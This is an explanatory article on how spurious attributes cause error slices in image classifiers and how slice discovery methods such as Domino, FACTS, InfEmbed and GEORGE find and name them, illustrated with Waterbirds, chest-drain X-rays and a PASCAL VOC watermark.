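# Finding spurious attributes in image datasets with slice discovery and captions

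## How a spurious attribute produces a group of errors

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list: waterbird or landbird, collapsed lung or no collapsed lung. Developers train it on labelled images and usually score it by accuracy, the share of held-out images (labelled images kept out of training) that it labels correctly. A classifier can have high accuracy and still repeatedly mislabel one recognisable kind of image. The reason is often a spurious attribute, a property of the image that tends to occur with the label in the dataset but does not define the class, such as the water behind a duck. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that a high score alone does not show whether a model is robust or merely "right for the wrong reasons".

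A slice is a set of images that share an attribute a person can name, such as photos of vintage cars, the example in Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*. An error slice is one on which the model is clearly less accurate than it is elsewhere. Images rarely come with a full list of their attributes, which would make error slices easy to find, so researchers have built slice discovery methods. These take a model and labelled images and return candidate error slices without being told the attributes.

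Many of these methods start from an embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents an image or a text. Similar images tend to get similar numbers, so a program can group them. CLIP is a model that embeds images and texts in the same space, so a program can measure how well a phrase like "a bird on a beach" fits a photograph. Other methods use a captioner, a model that describes images in words, and then look for words that appear unusually often in the captions of misclassified images.

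### Waterbirds

The standard teaching example is an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled waterbirds, and all other birds are labelled landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95 per cent of each class appears on the matching background and 5 per cent on the other. The set has 4,795 images, with only 56 in the smallest group. *ExMap* (2024) and *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) give the same four group counts, which appear below next to invented accuracies.

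| Group | Training images | Invented accuracy | Images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99% | 3,463 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 80% | 147 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 60% | 34 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95% | 1,004 |

Suppose a classifier with these accuracies is tested on new images in the same proportions. It gets 4,648 of 4,795 right, an average of 96.9 per cent. The average does not reveal the 60 per cent accuracy on waterbirds on land, because that group is too small to affect it much. If the model got every waterbird on land wrong, the average would still be 96.2 per cent.

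Reading through the mistakes is of limited help, because only 22 or so of about 147 are waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on water account for more than twice as many mistakes because there are so many more of them in the dataset. Waterbirds on land stand out by their error rate, but computing that rate requires knowing which correctly classified images also belong to the group. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any group defined by class and attribute. Here it is 60 per cent.

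The average also depends on the mix of images behind it. Sagawa and colleagues gave each class equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in their validation and test sets, so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, with 133 waterbirds on each. On that mix the invented classifier averages 86.8 per cent, ten points lower, without a single change to the model. (When they report an average, they weight the groups back to the training proportions.)

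The invented numbers are close to real results. In their experiments, a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average and 60.0 per cent on the worst group.

### Where the errors come from

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or 95.0 per cent. Ordinary training reduces the average error, so it strongly favours this rule and puts little pressure on the model to drop it. A large network has enough capacity to fit the other 240 images one by one. The ResNet-50 above did so, scoring 100 per cent on the training images in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and its accuracy differed between groups only on new images.

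Predictions on the training set can therefore look perfect even when an error slice exists, so anyone looking for one in a network trained this long has to use held-out images.

After a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the exceptions, the same kind of network averaged 93.8 per cent accuracy and got 6.7 per cent on the worst group. The background-only rule would score 95.0 per cent and zero. The similar scores suggest that the network relied largely on the background at this stage, but they don't prove it, because a network that had simply learned to answer "landbird" too often would also do badly on waterbirds on land. The later rise to 60 per cent on the worst group is consistent with a network that uses both the bird and the background, and goes wrong when the background outweighs the bird.

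The same pattern appears in other datasets. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained classifiers on several datasets with a built-in confounder. All had high overall accuracy on training and validation data, but worst-group accuracy on unseen data was below 10 per cent in several cases. The effect was particularly strong where the confounder tracked the label more closely.

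### What counts as an error slice

"Clearly below" needs a number. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a paper that introduces a method for clustering embeddings, write the condition like this:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=0]-\varepsilon$$

Here X is an image, Y its label and h the model. The function ℓ scores a prediction (for accuracy, 1 if right and 0 if wrong), and S is 1 for images in the slice and 0 for all others. So the mean score inside the slice must be lower than the mean score outside it by more than a margin ε. The right margin depends on the application; the paper's experiments use 10 points of accuracy.

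In the invented example, waterbirds on land score 60 against 97.4 for all other images, and landbirds on water score 80 against 97.6. Both groups are error slices at a margin of 10 points. Waterbirds on water are not, since they score 95 against 97.5. Neither background is an error slice by itself, because all the images with water score 92.8 and all the images with land score 98.4, a gap of less than 6 points. Land backgrounds have the higher score even though they include the worst group, waterbirds on land. The failure shows up only when one groups the images by both attribute and class.

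The formula in the definition uses true means, but a practitioner can only estimate them from a sample. With 56 held-out images, an accuracy of 60 per cent has an uncertainty of roughly 13 points either way. Low accuracy alone also does not make a set of images an error slice. The set of all misclassified images has an accuracy of zero, but its images may have nothing else in common. *GH-ESD* (2025) therefore describes error slices as systematic failures on "semantically coherent subsets".

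Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported cases of models doing worse on a coherent subset and sorted them by cause: a rare subgroup, a correlated attribute, or wrong labels.

A rare subgroup contributes so little to the training error that the model may never learn it properly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, re-examined a hip-fracture detector with near-perfect overall results. It caught 98.1 per cent of all fractures but only 91.1 per cent of cervical ones, which made up 13 per cent of the fractures. The detection rate for cervical fractures was about 8 points lower than for the remaining fractures, a gap that would fall within a 10-point margin but might still matter to a hospital. Rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, because the model caught 95.7 per cent of subtrochanteric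 fractures, which were even rarer.

A model that learns to predict a class from a correlated attribute fails on images where only one of the two is present. Wrong labels can also produce a group of errors. Annotators may disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or an automatic labelling rule may fail on images from one make of scanner, and a model trained on those labels does worse on those particular images.

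Of these causes, only correlation involves a spurious attribute, but the causes overlap. Waterbirds on land, for example, go against the correlation and are also rare, at 1.2 per cent of the training set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add another cause, features that are hard to see. The hip-fracture model caught only 90.0 per cent of the fractures that a radiologist had classed as subtle. A method can therefore find an error slice without finding a spurious attribute.

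### Chest drains and a watermark

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, but researchers found two real cases by deliberately inspecting trained models. In one case they reviewed the model's mistakes, and in the other they mapped which parts of an image its answer depended on. The two cases support rather different conclusions.

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that is plainly visible on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist review the mistakes of an existing network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the pneumothorax cases that the network had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80 per cent did. The team measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative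 one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The clinical cost falls in the worst possible place. A patient with a drain is already under treatment, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

Later papers, including Domino, describe this as a model relying on drains. They may well be right, but the AUC figures alone show only that performance is lower on one group. The same gap could arise if patients with drains tended to have larger collapses, which are easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models gave higher confidence to images with drains across datasets and sexes, whether the images were labelled positive or negative. Larger collapses cannot explain the higher confidence on images labelled as having no collapse. Still, these comparisons are between different patients, and those with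 drains may differ in other visible ways.

PASCAL VOC is a benchmark of photographs in 20 classes, which its makers collected automatically from the photo site Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image and feeds the result to a simple linear model. They computed heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed to the output. For certain horse pictures, the contribution came mostly from the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images in the 2007 edition had such a tag.

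They then cut the tag out of the pictures, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its prediction from car to horse. These results are direct evidence of reliance, meaning that the model's output changes when only the attribute is changed. Removing the tag barely changed the output of a deep neural network they tested alongside it.

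Nobody could have detected the shortcut from the benchmark score. The 2019 preprint *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* reports average precision on horses (a measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest) of 80.45 for the classifier that used the tag and 81.60 for the network that did not. The held-out images came from the same source as the training images and carried the same tags, so the shortcut worked on them too. Lapuschkin and colleagues give no separate score for horses without a tag, so the size of the error slice is unknown, although the classifier's reliance on the tag is well established. In the chest-drain case, researchers measured the gap and inferred the reliance.

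### Three separate claims

It is easy to slide from one finding to another in cases like these, and three claims need keeping apart:

1. Correlation: the attribute goes with the label in the dataset. Checking this takes labels and attributes, and no model.
2. Lower accuracy: the model does worse on the group. Checking this takes the model's predictions on enough held-out images from the group.
3. Reliance: the model's output changes when the attribute alone changes. Checking this takes some form of intervention, such as editing the image.

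A spurious correlation in the training data does not always produce a group of errors. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a model on the same Waterbirds images, with the same 95 to 5 split, using group DRO. This method uses the group labels during training to reduce the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. With tuned settings, the model reached 91.4 per cent accuracy on the worst group and 93.5 per cent on average, compared with 63.7 and 97.0 per cent for ordinary training with similar tuning. The error slice almost disappeared although the correlation between water and waterbirds was unchanged, so a prediction based only on counting backgrounds would have been wrong for this model.

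A model can also be less accurate on a group of images without relying on a spurious attribute. MURA is a set of X-rays of limbs and joints labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. When a radiologist reviewed the images, only 60 per cent of the degenerative cases turned out to have been originally labelled abnormal. Poor labels and faint signs of disease are enough to explain the gap. The worn joint is itself the abnormality that the model should detect, not a spurious attribute such as a drain or watermark.

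Accuracy can differ between images with and without an attribute even when the attribute has no effect on the model. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that in audits comparing demographic groups, an apparent gap may come from case mix, if the groups differ in which findings they contain. Suppose a model gets 95 per cent of plain cases right and 70 per cent of subtle ones, whoever the patient is. If one hospital sends 10 per cent subtle cases and another sends 60 per cent, accuracy is 92.5 per cent for the first and 80.0 per cent for the second. The second hospital's images satisfy the definition of an error slice, and if its logo is printed in the corner of every X-ray, a slice discovery method could return the logo, even though erasing it would not change the model's accuracy. The paper's remedy is to sample the same grid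 of findings and labels for every group before comparing them.

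## Choosing the images and the embedding

Before clustering, a practitioner has to choose which images to search and how to embed them. A poor choice of either can hide an error slice completely.

### Which images to search

The images should be held out from training, since a network trained for long enough can fit even the exceptions to a correlation. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) measured this on NICO++, a collection of photographs of animals, plants and vehicles in settings such as grass, water and dim light. The images were selected so that 95 per cent of those in each setting belonged to one class. At its peak training accuracy, an ordinary network was only 0.1 points less accurate on the exceptions than on the images that followed the pattern.

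Many methods search one class at a time, because failures like those on Waterbirds barely show when images are grouped by background alone. Yenamandra and colleagues therefore cluster each class separately. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, clusters all classes together but includes the labels when fitting the clusters, which makes clusters that mix classes less likely but still possible.

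Searching each class separately splits up errors that one cue causes in several classes. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) searched all classes of an ImageNet classifier together and found a slice made up mostly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that contributed most to these errors all showed a clock hand, which apparently looks enough like a thin snake to cause misclassifications.

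The number of errors to analyse depends on the mix of held-out images. The official Waterbirds validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, contains 133 waterbirds on land among its 1,199 images. A set of the same size in the training proportions would contain about 14. Suppose a model misclassifies 40 per cent of waterbirds on land and 5 per cent of waterbirds on water.

| | Official set | Training proportions |
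|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 133 | 14 |
| Errors among them | 53 | 6 |
| Waterbirds on water | 133 | 264 |
| Errors among them | 7 | 13 |

In the official set, about nine in ten misclassified waterbirds are on land, and a person scrolling through them would probably notice. If the set had the training proportions, only about three in ten would be on land. The uncertainty in the accuracy for waterbirds on land would also grow, from roughly 8 points either way to 26. Collecting 53 misclassified waterbirds on land at those proportions would take about 11,400 held-out images, nearly as many as the 11,788 in the whole dataset.

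There is no agreed minimum number of errors, but published settings give a rough idea. In two of their case studies, Wang and colleagues looked for slices with at least 25 images and at most 40 per cent accuracy, which means at least 15 errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Spotlight, an earlier method that searches an embedding for regions of high error, with the recommended minimum slice size of 2 per cent of the validation data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of the training images. If they made up the same share of the validation data, no Spotlight slice with this setting could consist of them alone, however many images one collected.

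Using the balanced set gives a method information that a practitioner would lack. Somebody had to know the backgrounds to balance them, and a person who knows the background of every image can compute the accuracy of each group directly. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), whose method *CB-SLICE* groups errors by the concepts the model mispredicted, resampled the validation images to match the training proportions so that this knowledge would not leak into model selection. Their set has 3,696 images, three times as many as the official one, but only 44 of them show waterbirds on land. An ordinary network got 75.0 per cent of those right, which leaves 11 errors, compared with about 30 among waterbirds on water.

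The choice of image set may considerably affect published scores. Researchers usually test methods on planted slices, which are error slices they caused on purpose so that they know the right answer. A common score is Precision@10, the share of a found slice's ten top-ranked images that belong to the planted slice. On Waterbirds, Domino scored 1.0 when Yenamandra and colleagues ran it with the standard splits, and 0.53 when Konforti and colleagues ran it on an ordinary network with the resampled set. The teams also used different networks, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

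Matching the training proportions doesn't help if the held-out images contain no exceptions. A shortcut can then go unnoticed, as the one based on horse tags did in PASCAL VOC. Wang and colleagues say a major limitation of their method is that the validation set has to include the kind of error one is looking for. Images from a second source, such as another hospital, are more likely to include it.

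### Making the errors more numerous

When a model misclassifies only a handful of the exceptions, one option is to train a second model that gets more of them wrong. FACTS ("First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice") starts by training a network with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits how complicated a rule the network can learn. A rule based on the background is often simpler than one based on the bird, so the network tends to learn the background rule and has little capacity left to fit the exceptions.

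The penalty has to be strong enough to have this effect, but not so strong that the network learns nothing. Yenamandra and colleagues try five strengths, from 0.001 to 2.0, and keep each network as it was when its training accuracy peaked. For each strength λ they compute

$$\sigma(\lambda)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\operatorname{Var}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\big[p_\lambda(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here C is the number of classes, D_c the set of images in class c, and p_λ(y | x) the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The variance is high when the network is confidently right about some images in a class and confidently wrong about others. It is 0.03 if 95 per cent of a class gets a probability of 0.9 and the rest get 0.1, and zero if every image gets 0.9. The team keeps the network with the highest value, which can be computed without attribute labels.

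On the NICO++ images described above, the amplified network was 23 points less accurate on the exceptions than on the other training images, while the gap for the ordinary network was 0.1 points. The amplified network's errors therefore help reveal exceptions in the training set, which usually contains many more of them than a validation set. Sorting each class by the probability the network assigns to the correct label, lowest first, moves the exceptions towards the top of the list. The average precision of this ranking was 0.31, against 0.14 with an ordinary network, though many images near the top still follow the correlation.

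The second step divides the exceptions into groups. FACTS clusters each class's validation images by their CLIP embeddings and the amplified network's scores for all the classes. In NICO++, each class has five planted slices, one for each setting in which the class is rare. FACTS reached a Precision@10 of 0.62 on this dataset, against 0.27 for Domino. Its precision fell to 0.36 when it used an ordinary network's scores instead, so much of the advantage depends on the amplification. No class has more than one planted slice in Waterbirds or in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and the two methods tied on both.

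The drawback is that the practitioner examines a different model from the one they will deploy. Yenamandra and colleagues show images that the ordinary network classifies correctly and the amplified one gets wrong. Their heatmaps for these images highlight the object for the ordinary network and the setting for the amplified one. FACTS can therefore return a group of images that goes against a correlation in the dataset but that the deployed model classifies well, so the practitioner still has to test that model on the group.

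FACTS is also narrower than a general slice discovery method. It looks only for correlations, and it assumes that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the class and that no image has more than one such attribute. The team tested it only on ResNet-50 networks. Training several networks takes more compute, and a lighter version that relaxed the penalty during a single run gave no consistent gains on the harder NICO++ data.

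### Comparing the embeddings

The easiest embedding to get is the model's own last layer, the numbers it uses to compute its class scores. The embedding can also come from a separate network, such as BiT, a general-purpose image network trained without text, or CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. For specialised images there are networks such as ConVIRT, which Eyuboglu and colleagues trained on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

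They compared these options by keeping Domino's clustering fixed and changing only the embedding. In one set of tests, they simulated models by drawing predictions at random, with a higher error rate inside the planted slice. On photographs, CLIP reached a mean Precision@10 of 0.570, which was 9 points above BiT and 23 points above a network with random weights. The random network still scored about 0.34, presumably because the clustering also uses the labels and predictions, so its score is a better baseline for CLIP than zero.

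Simulated models have no layers, so a model's own activations could be tested as an embedding only with trained models. In those tests, CLIP and BiT tied, and both beat the model's own activations by nearly 15 points. The tie weakens the case for using CLIP to find slices in photographs. CLIP's remaining advantage is its link to text, which helps with naming a slice afterwards.

For spurious attributes, however, the average gap of 15 points is misleading, because the gap was much smaller on slices that came from a correlation. On chest X-rays, the model's own activations did worst on rare subgroups and wrongly labelled groups but were competitive with the text-trained embeddings on correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a model that uses a correlated attribute to make predictions will probably capture information about it in its activations. There is no similar reason to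 expect a model to represent a rare subgroup separately if it has never learned to recognise that subgroup.

The model computes its output from its last layer, so an attribute that changes the output must also change the last layer. An outside network such as CLIP may give nearly the same embedding to two images for which the model produces very different outputs. However, the last layer can also encode attributes that don't affect the output, and a change that alters a prediction may be too small, compared with all the other variation between images, to produce a separate cluster.

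The FACTS experiments support the same conclusion for a model that relies heavily on the correlation. On NICO++, clustering by the amplified network's class scores alone gave a Precision@10 of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for CLIP alone. These results are a reason to try the model's own activations as well as an outside embedding. If the model is available only through an interface that returns predictions, an outside embedding is the only choice.

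Specialised images may need an embedding trained on similar images. Eyuboglu and colleagues expect CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, but they left it out of their X-ray comparison. In that comparison, which used simulated models, ConVIRT scored 0.765 and BiT, a general image network, was not far behind at 0.695. The team trained ConVIRT on 89,651 pairs of X-rays and reports, from patients they excluded from the later search for slices. A hospital without such a collection could reasonably start with a general network and the model's own activations.

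### Grouping errors by their training images

InfEmbed, the method of Wang and colleagues, groups test images according to the training images that influenced their predictions. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much the error on a test image would change if the model were retrained without a particular training image. Each test image therefore has a very long list of estimates, one for every training image. InfEmbed compresses this list to about 100 numbers, called the influence embedding, and clusters the test images by their embeddings.

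A simplified case shows what brings two images together. If one considers only the model's last layer and leaves out a correction for the curvature of the error function, the similarity of two images is

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;x^{\top}x'$$

x is the image's last-layer representation, y is its label (1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere), and p is the model's predicted probabilities. The primes mark the second image. If the model calls two waterbirds landbirds with probability 0.9, y − p is (0.9, −0.9) for each, and the first factor is 1.62. The factor is −1.62 for one of these waterbirds and a landbird that the model calls a waterbird with the same confidence. It is 0.018 for one of them and a waterbird that the model gets right with probability 0.99. Two images therefore score as similar when the model makes the same mistake on both and represents them similarly.

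Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on the trained models from Domino's benchmark. The table gives the precision of the ten top-ranked images.

| Cause of the planted slice | Photographs: Domino | Photographs: InfEmbed | X-rays: Domino | X-rays: InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

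The largest gains are on rare subgroups. The gain for correlations is 10 points on photographs but only 2 on X-rays. InfEmbed also clusters differently from Domino, so these differences may not come from the embedding alone.

Influence embeddings can also help find spurious attributes by tracing a slice's errors back to particular training images. Wang and colleagues tested this on a model that sorts X-rays into five age groups. In three separate runs, they added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of the mid-puberty class and left the test images unchanged. Each time, the worst slice consisted of mid-puberty images, and around 80 per cent of the training images that most increased its error carried the added cue.

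Finding the slice was not a hard test, because none of the mid-puberty test images had the cue and accuracy for that class alone would probably have revealed the problem. Tracing the problem to the altered training images is more impressive, although a person still has to work out what those images have in common.

The method needs the training data and full access to the model, and estimating the influences takes far more computation than the clustering. For an ImageNet classifier, the team reduced the computation by using only the last parts of the network, which have 8.9 million parameters.

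### Attributes missing from the embedding

If an embedding gives nearly the same numbers to images with and without an attribute, clustering those numbers can't separate the images. Shrinking the images can cause this. For one of their X-ray embeddings, Eyuboglu and colleagues shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels. A hospital marker 10 pixels wide on a 2,000-pixel-wide X-ray would become about one pixel wide. The loss is harmless if the classifier uses the same shrunken images, but a classifier that takes larger images could still rely on the marker.

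An embedding can also miss attributes that its training text doesn't mention. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that the reports used to train a medical embedding mention the possible correlates, such as the patient's age. Radiologists have little reason to write about a scanner's logo, so training on their reports does little to make a network encode it. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that embeddings trained on text and images from the web may reflect social biases, and ask whether this makes some groups less likely to turn up as error slices.

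To check whether an embedding captures a suspected attribute, one can label a few dozen images with and without the attribute and train a basic classifier on their embeddings. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, a search that returns no slice for that attribute is not evidence of whether the model fails on it. This check doesn't help with attributes that nobody has thought of, so it is worth repeating the search with a second embedding.

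## Clustering the embeddings into slices

Clustering on embeddings alone groups images that look alike, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. Sorting by error alone groups misclassified images that may not look alike. Slice discovery methods differ mostly in how they combine embeddings with errors. Domino is a good one to learn first because a single parameter sets the balance between the two.

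### Domino's mixture model

Domino uses three things for each held-out image: its embedding z, its true label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ. When the embedding is long (more than 256 numbers, say), Eyuboglu and colleagues first compress it to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. They then fit a mixture model, a statistical description of the data as a blend of several groups. Each group is a candidate slice, and the mixture describes it with four things:

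- its share of all the images;
- a Gaussian, or bell curve, over embeddings, with a centre and a separate spread in each dimension;
- a categorical distribution over true labels, which is just a list of probabilities such as 90 per cent waterbird and 10 per cent landbird;
- a second categorical distribution, over the classifier's predictions.

Fitting the mixture means choosing all these numbers to make the following quantity as large as possible:

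$$\sum_{i}\log\Big(\sum_{j}s_{ij}\Big),\qquad s_{ij}=\pi_j\,N_j(z_i)\,\big[\,p_j(y_i)\,\hat p_j(\hat y_i)\,\big]^{\gamma}$$

Here i indexes the images and j the slices in the mixture. For slice j, π_j is its share of the images, N_j is its Gaussian, and p_j and p̂_j are its lists of probabilities for the true labels and the predictions. For each image and slice, the formula multiplies the slice's share by how well the image's embedding, label and prediction fit that slice. It sums these products over the slices, takes the logarithm, and sums the results over the images. When γ (gamma) is 1, this is an ordinary log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the mixture gives to the data. Other values of γ change how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding.

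Multiplying the factors assumes that the embedding, the label and the prediction are independent within a slice, so that once we know an image's slice, its label gives no further information about its prediction. This is false for many slices that mix classes. Suppose a slice is half waterbirds and half landbirds. Half of the predictions are "waterbird" whether the classifier gets every image right or swaps the two classes and gets every image wrong, so the mixture describes both cases in the same way. The problem goes away when all the images in a slice have the same label and the same prediction, and Domino's starting point favours such slices.

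Eyuboglu and colleagues fit the mixture by expectation-maximization. The expectation step computes the probability that each image belongs to each slice, given the current slice parameters. The maximization step re-estimates each slice's share of the images, centre, spread, and label and prediction frequencies, weighting each image by its probability of belonging to that slice. The two steps repeat until the objective stops rising. Gamma directly affects only the expectation step, because the best label probabilities for a slice are the weighted frequencies whatever the value of gamma.

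This procedure finds the best solution near its starting point, which may not be the best overall, so the starting point matters. The team first tried starting from an ordinary clustering of the embeddings, but the resulting slices mixed correct and incorrect predictions too much. They now start each slice from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts images by true label and predicted label. For example, one slice might start from the waterbirds that were misclassified as landbirds. They also add a little random noise so that slices starting from the same cell don't stay identical.

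The clustering uses 25 slices. With two classes, the confusion matrix has four cells, so each cell starts with at least six slices. With ten classes, it has 100 cells, and at least 75 start with none. Someone with many classes should therefore use more slices or search a few classes at a time.

The 25 slices cover all the images, including those that the classifier gets right, and Domino returns only the few with the largest value of

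$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lvert \hat p_c-p_c\rvert$$

where p_c is the share of class c among the slice's true labels and p̂_c its share among the predictions. If 90 per cent of a slice are waterbirds but the classifier predicts "waterbird" for only 30 per cent, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The half-and-half slice with the swapped classes would score zero, although every prediction in it is wrong. It's worth computing the accuracy of all 25 slices as well as reading the ones that Domino returns.

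### Setting gamma

Take one misclassified image and two slices of equal size, A and B, with the same probability for the image's label. The embedding favours A by 0.6 to 0.4. The classifier's prediction for this image has probability 0.1 in A and 0.8 in B. The size and label factors cancel, so the probability that the image belongs to B is

$$P(B)=\frac{0.4\times 0.8^{\gamma}}{0.4\times 0.8^{\gamma}+0.6\times 0.1^{\gamma}}$$

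At gamma 0 the prediction has no effect and the probability of B is 0.40, so the image more likely belongs to A, whose images it resembles. At gamma 1 the probability of B is 0.32 / 0.38, or 0.84. At gamma 10 the odds in favour of B are more than 700 million to one.

If gamma is too low, Domino reduces to ordinary clustering of the embeddings. The slices are easy to describe (birds on beaches, birds in flight), but the classifier may do no worse on them than on the rest of the data. If gamma is too high, the slices become cells of the confusion matrix, such as all the waterbirds that the classifier called landbirds, even if those images look very different from each other.

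A high gamma can also exaggerate a real weakness. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that gets 90 per cent of "zebras with people" right. A method that returns only the misclassified 10 per cent makes the classifier appear to fail on all of them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set gamma to 10 in their experiments. This is less extreme than the example above suggests, because the Gaussian there gave only a mild preference, and a Gaussian over 128 numbers can give a huge one. Suppose an image lies exactly at the centre of A, the two slices have the same spread, and B's centre is 0.57 standard deviations away in every dimension. The embedding then favours A by about a billion to one, which cancels the effect of the prediction at gamma 10. The right value therefore depends on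 the number of dimensions in the embedding, and 10 is only a starting point. They advise lowering gamma when the slices seem incoherent and raising it when the classifier isn't doing badly on them.

### Naming a slice by the nearest phrase

Domino can also attach a phrase to each slice if the embedding model handles both text and images, as CLIP does. It averages the embeddings of the slice's images, giving more weight to images that are more likely to belong to the slice, and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then embeds each phrase in a fixed list and returns the one whose embedding has the largest dot product (the sum of the products of corresponding entries) with that difference.

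The subtraction matters because what the images in a slice share is mostly their class. As an invented example, suppose an embedding had just three numbers, for bird, water and forest. If the average is (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) for waterbirds on land and (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) for all waterbirds, the difference is (0, −0.5, 0.5).

| Phrase | Its embedding | Score against the slice average | Score after subtracting the class average |
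|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a duck | (0.9, 0.4, 0) | 0.76 | −0.20 |
| a photo of a forest | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| a photo of a garden | (0.1, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| a photo of a lake | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.29 | −0.35 |

The subtraction changes the best phrase for the slice from "a photo of a duck", which is true but useless, to "a photo of a forest".

If "forest" is removed from the list, Domino returns "a photo of a garden", because it always returns the highest-scoring phrase, however low its score. A practitioner who trusted this phrase might collect photographs of ducks in gardens, which the classifier may already classify well.

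The lists in the Domino experiments were long but limited. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia after "a photo of", so no phrase on the list could describe a combination such as "a bird on a beach". For the CelebA faces, they wrote thirty templates with blanks, such as "a photo of a … woman", and filled the blanks using BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They kept the 10,000 most plausible of 100,000 results. For chest X-rays, the list consisted of 159,830 physicians' reports, so it could contain only what physicians write about.

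Slices defined by an absence are even harder to describe, and spurious attributes often produce them, such as collapsed lungs without a drain or horses without a copyright tag. Suppose the waterbirds in a slice have varied backgrounds and share only the lack of water. The difference in the toy example becomes (0, −0.5, 0). "Forest" scores highest again, now with a score of zero, and a phrase about pianos with an embedding of zeros would tie with it. A phrase can score highest here just because it is unrelated to water. When the returned phrases seem random, it makes sense to look for something the class usually contains and the slice lacks.

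### Clustering within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents GEORGE, which is older than Domino and has a different purpose. Its groups of training images are used to train a better classifier, so every training image must belong to a group. GEORGE splits each class separately, on the assumption that a class such as "benign skin lesion" contains several unlabelled subclasses. All the images in a cluster therefore share the same true label, so the formula doesn't need to include it.

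GEORGE reduces the classifier's last-layer embedding of each image to one or two numbers, then fits an ordinary Gaussian mixture to them. One way to reduce the embedding is UMAP, which draws a low-dimensional map that keeps nearby images close together. The other is to keep only the image's position along the line perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues call this position the loss component because it measures how far the image lies on the right or wrong side of the boundary.

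GEORGE never uses the predictions directly, so errors can influence the clusters only through the last layer. Sohoni and colleagues argue that this is often enough, because subclasses with a larger gap in accuracy are easier to separate in that layer.

Even a separable group can end up in a cluster with many other images. On Waterbirds, where the automatic choice was the loss component, every run produced a cluster containing at least 91 per cent of all the waterbirds on land, but these images made up as little as 19 per cent of the cluster. With 56 of them in the training set, that is about 51 in a cluster of 268. Someone looking at ten random images from the cluster would see about two waterbirds on land and eight other waterbirds, and would probably not spot the pattern. The team admits that using the loss component "essentially amounts to just picking the examples that the original network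 got wrong", or nearly wrong. Such a cluster can be good enough for retraining, but it makes the attribute hard for a person to name.

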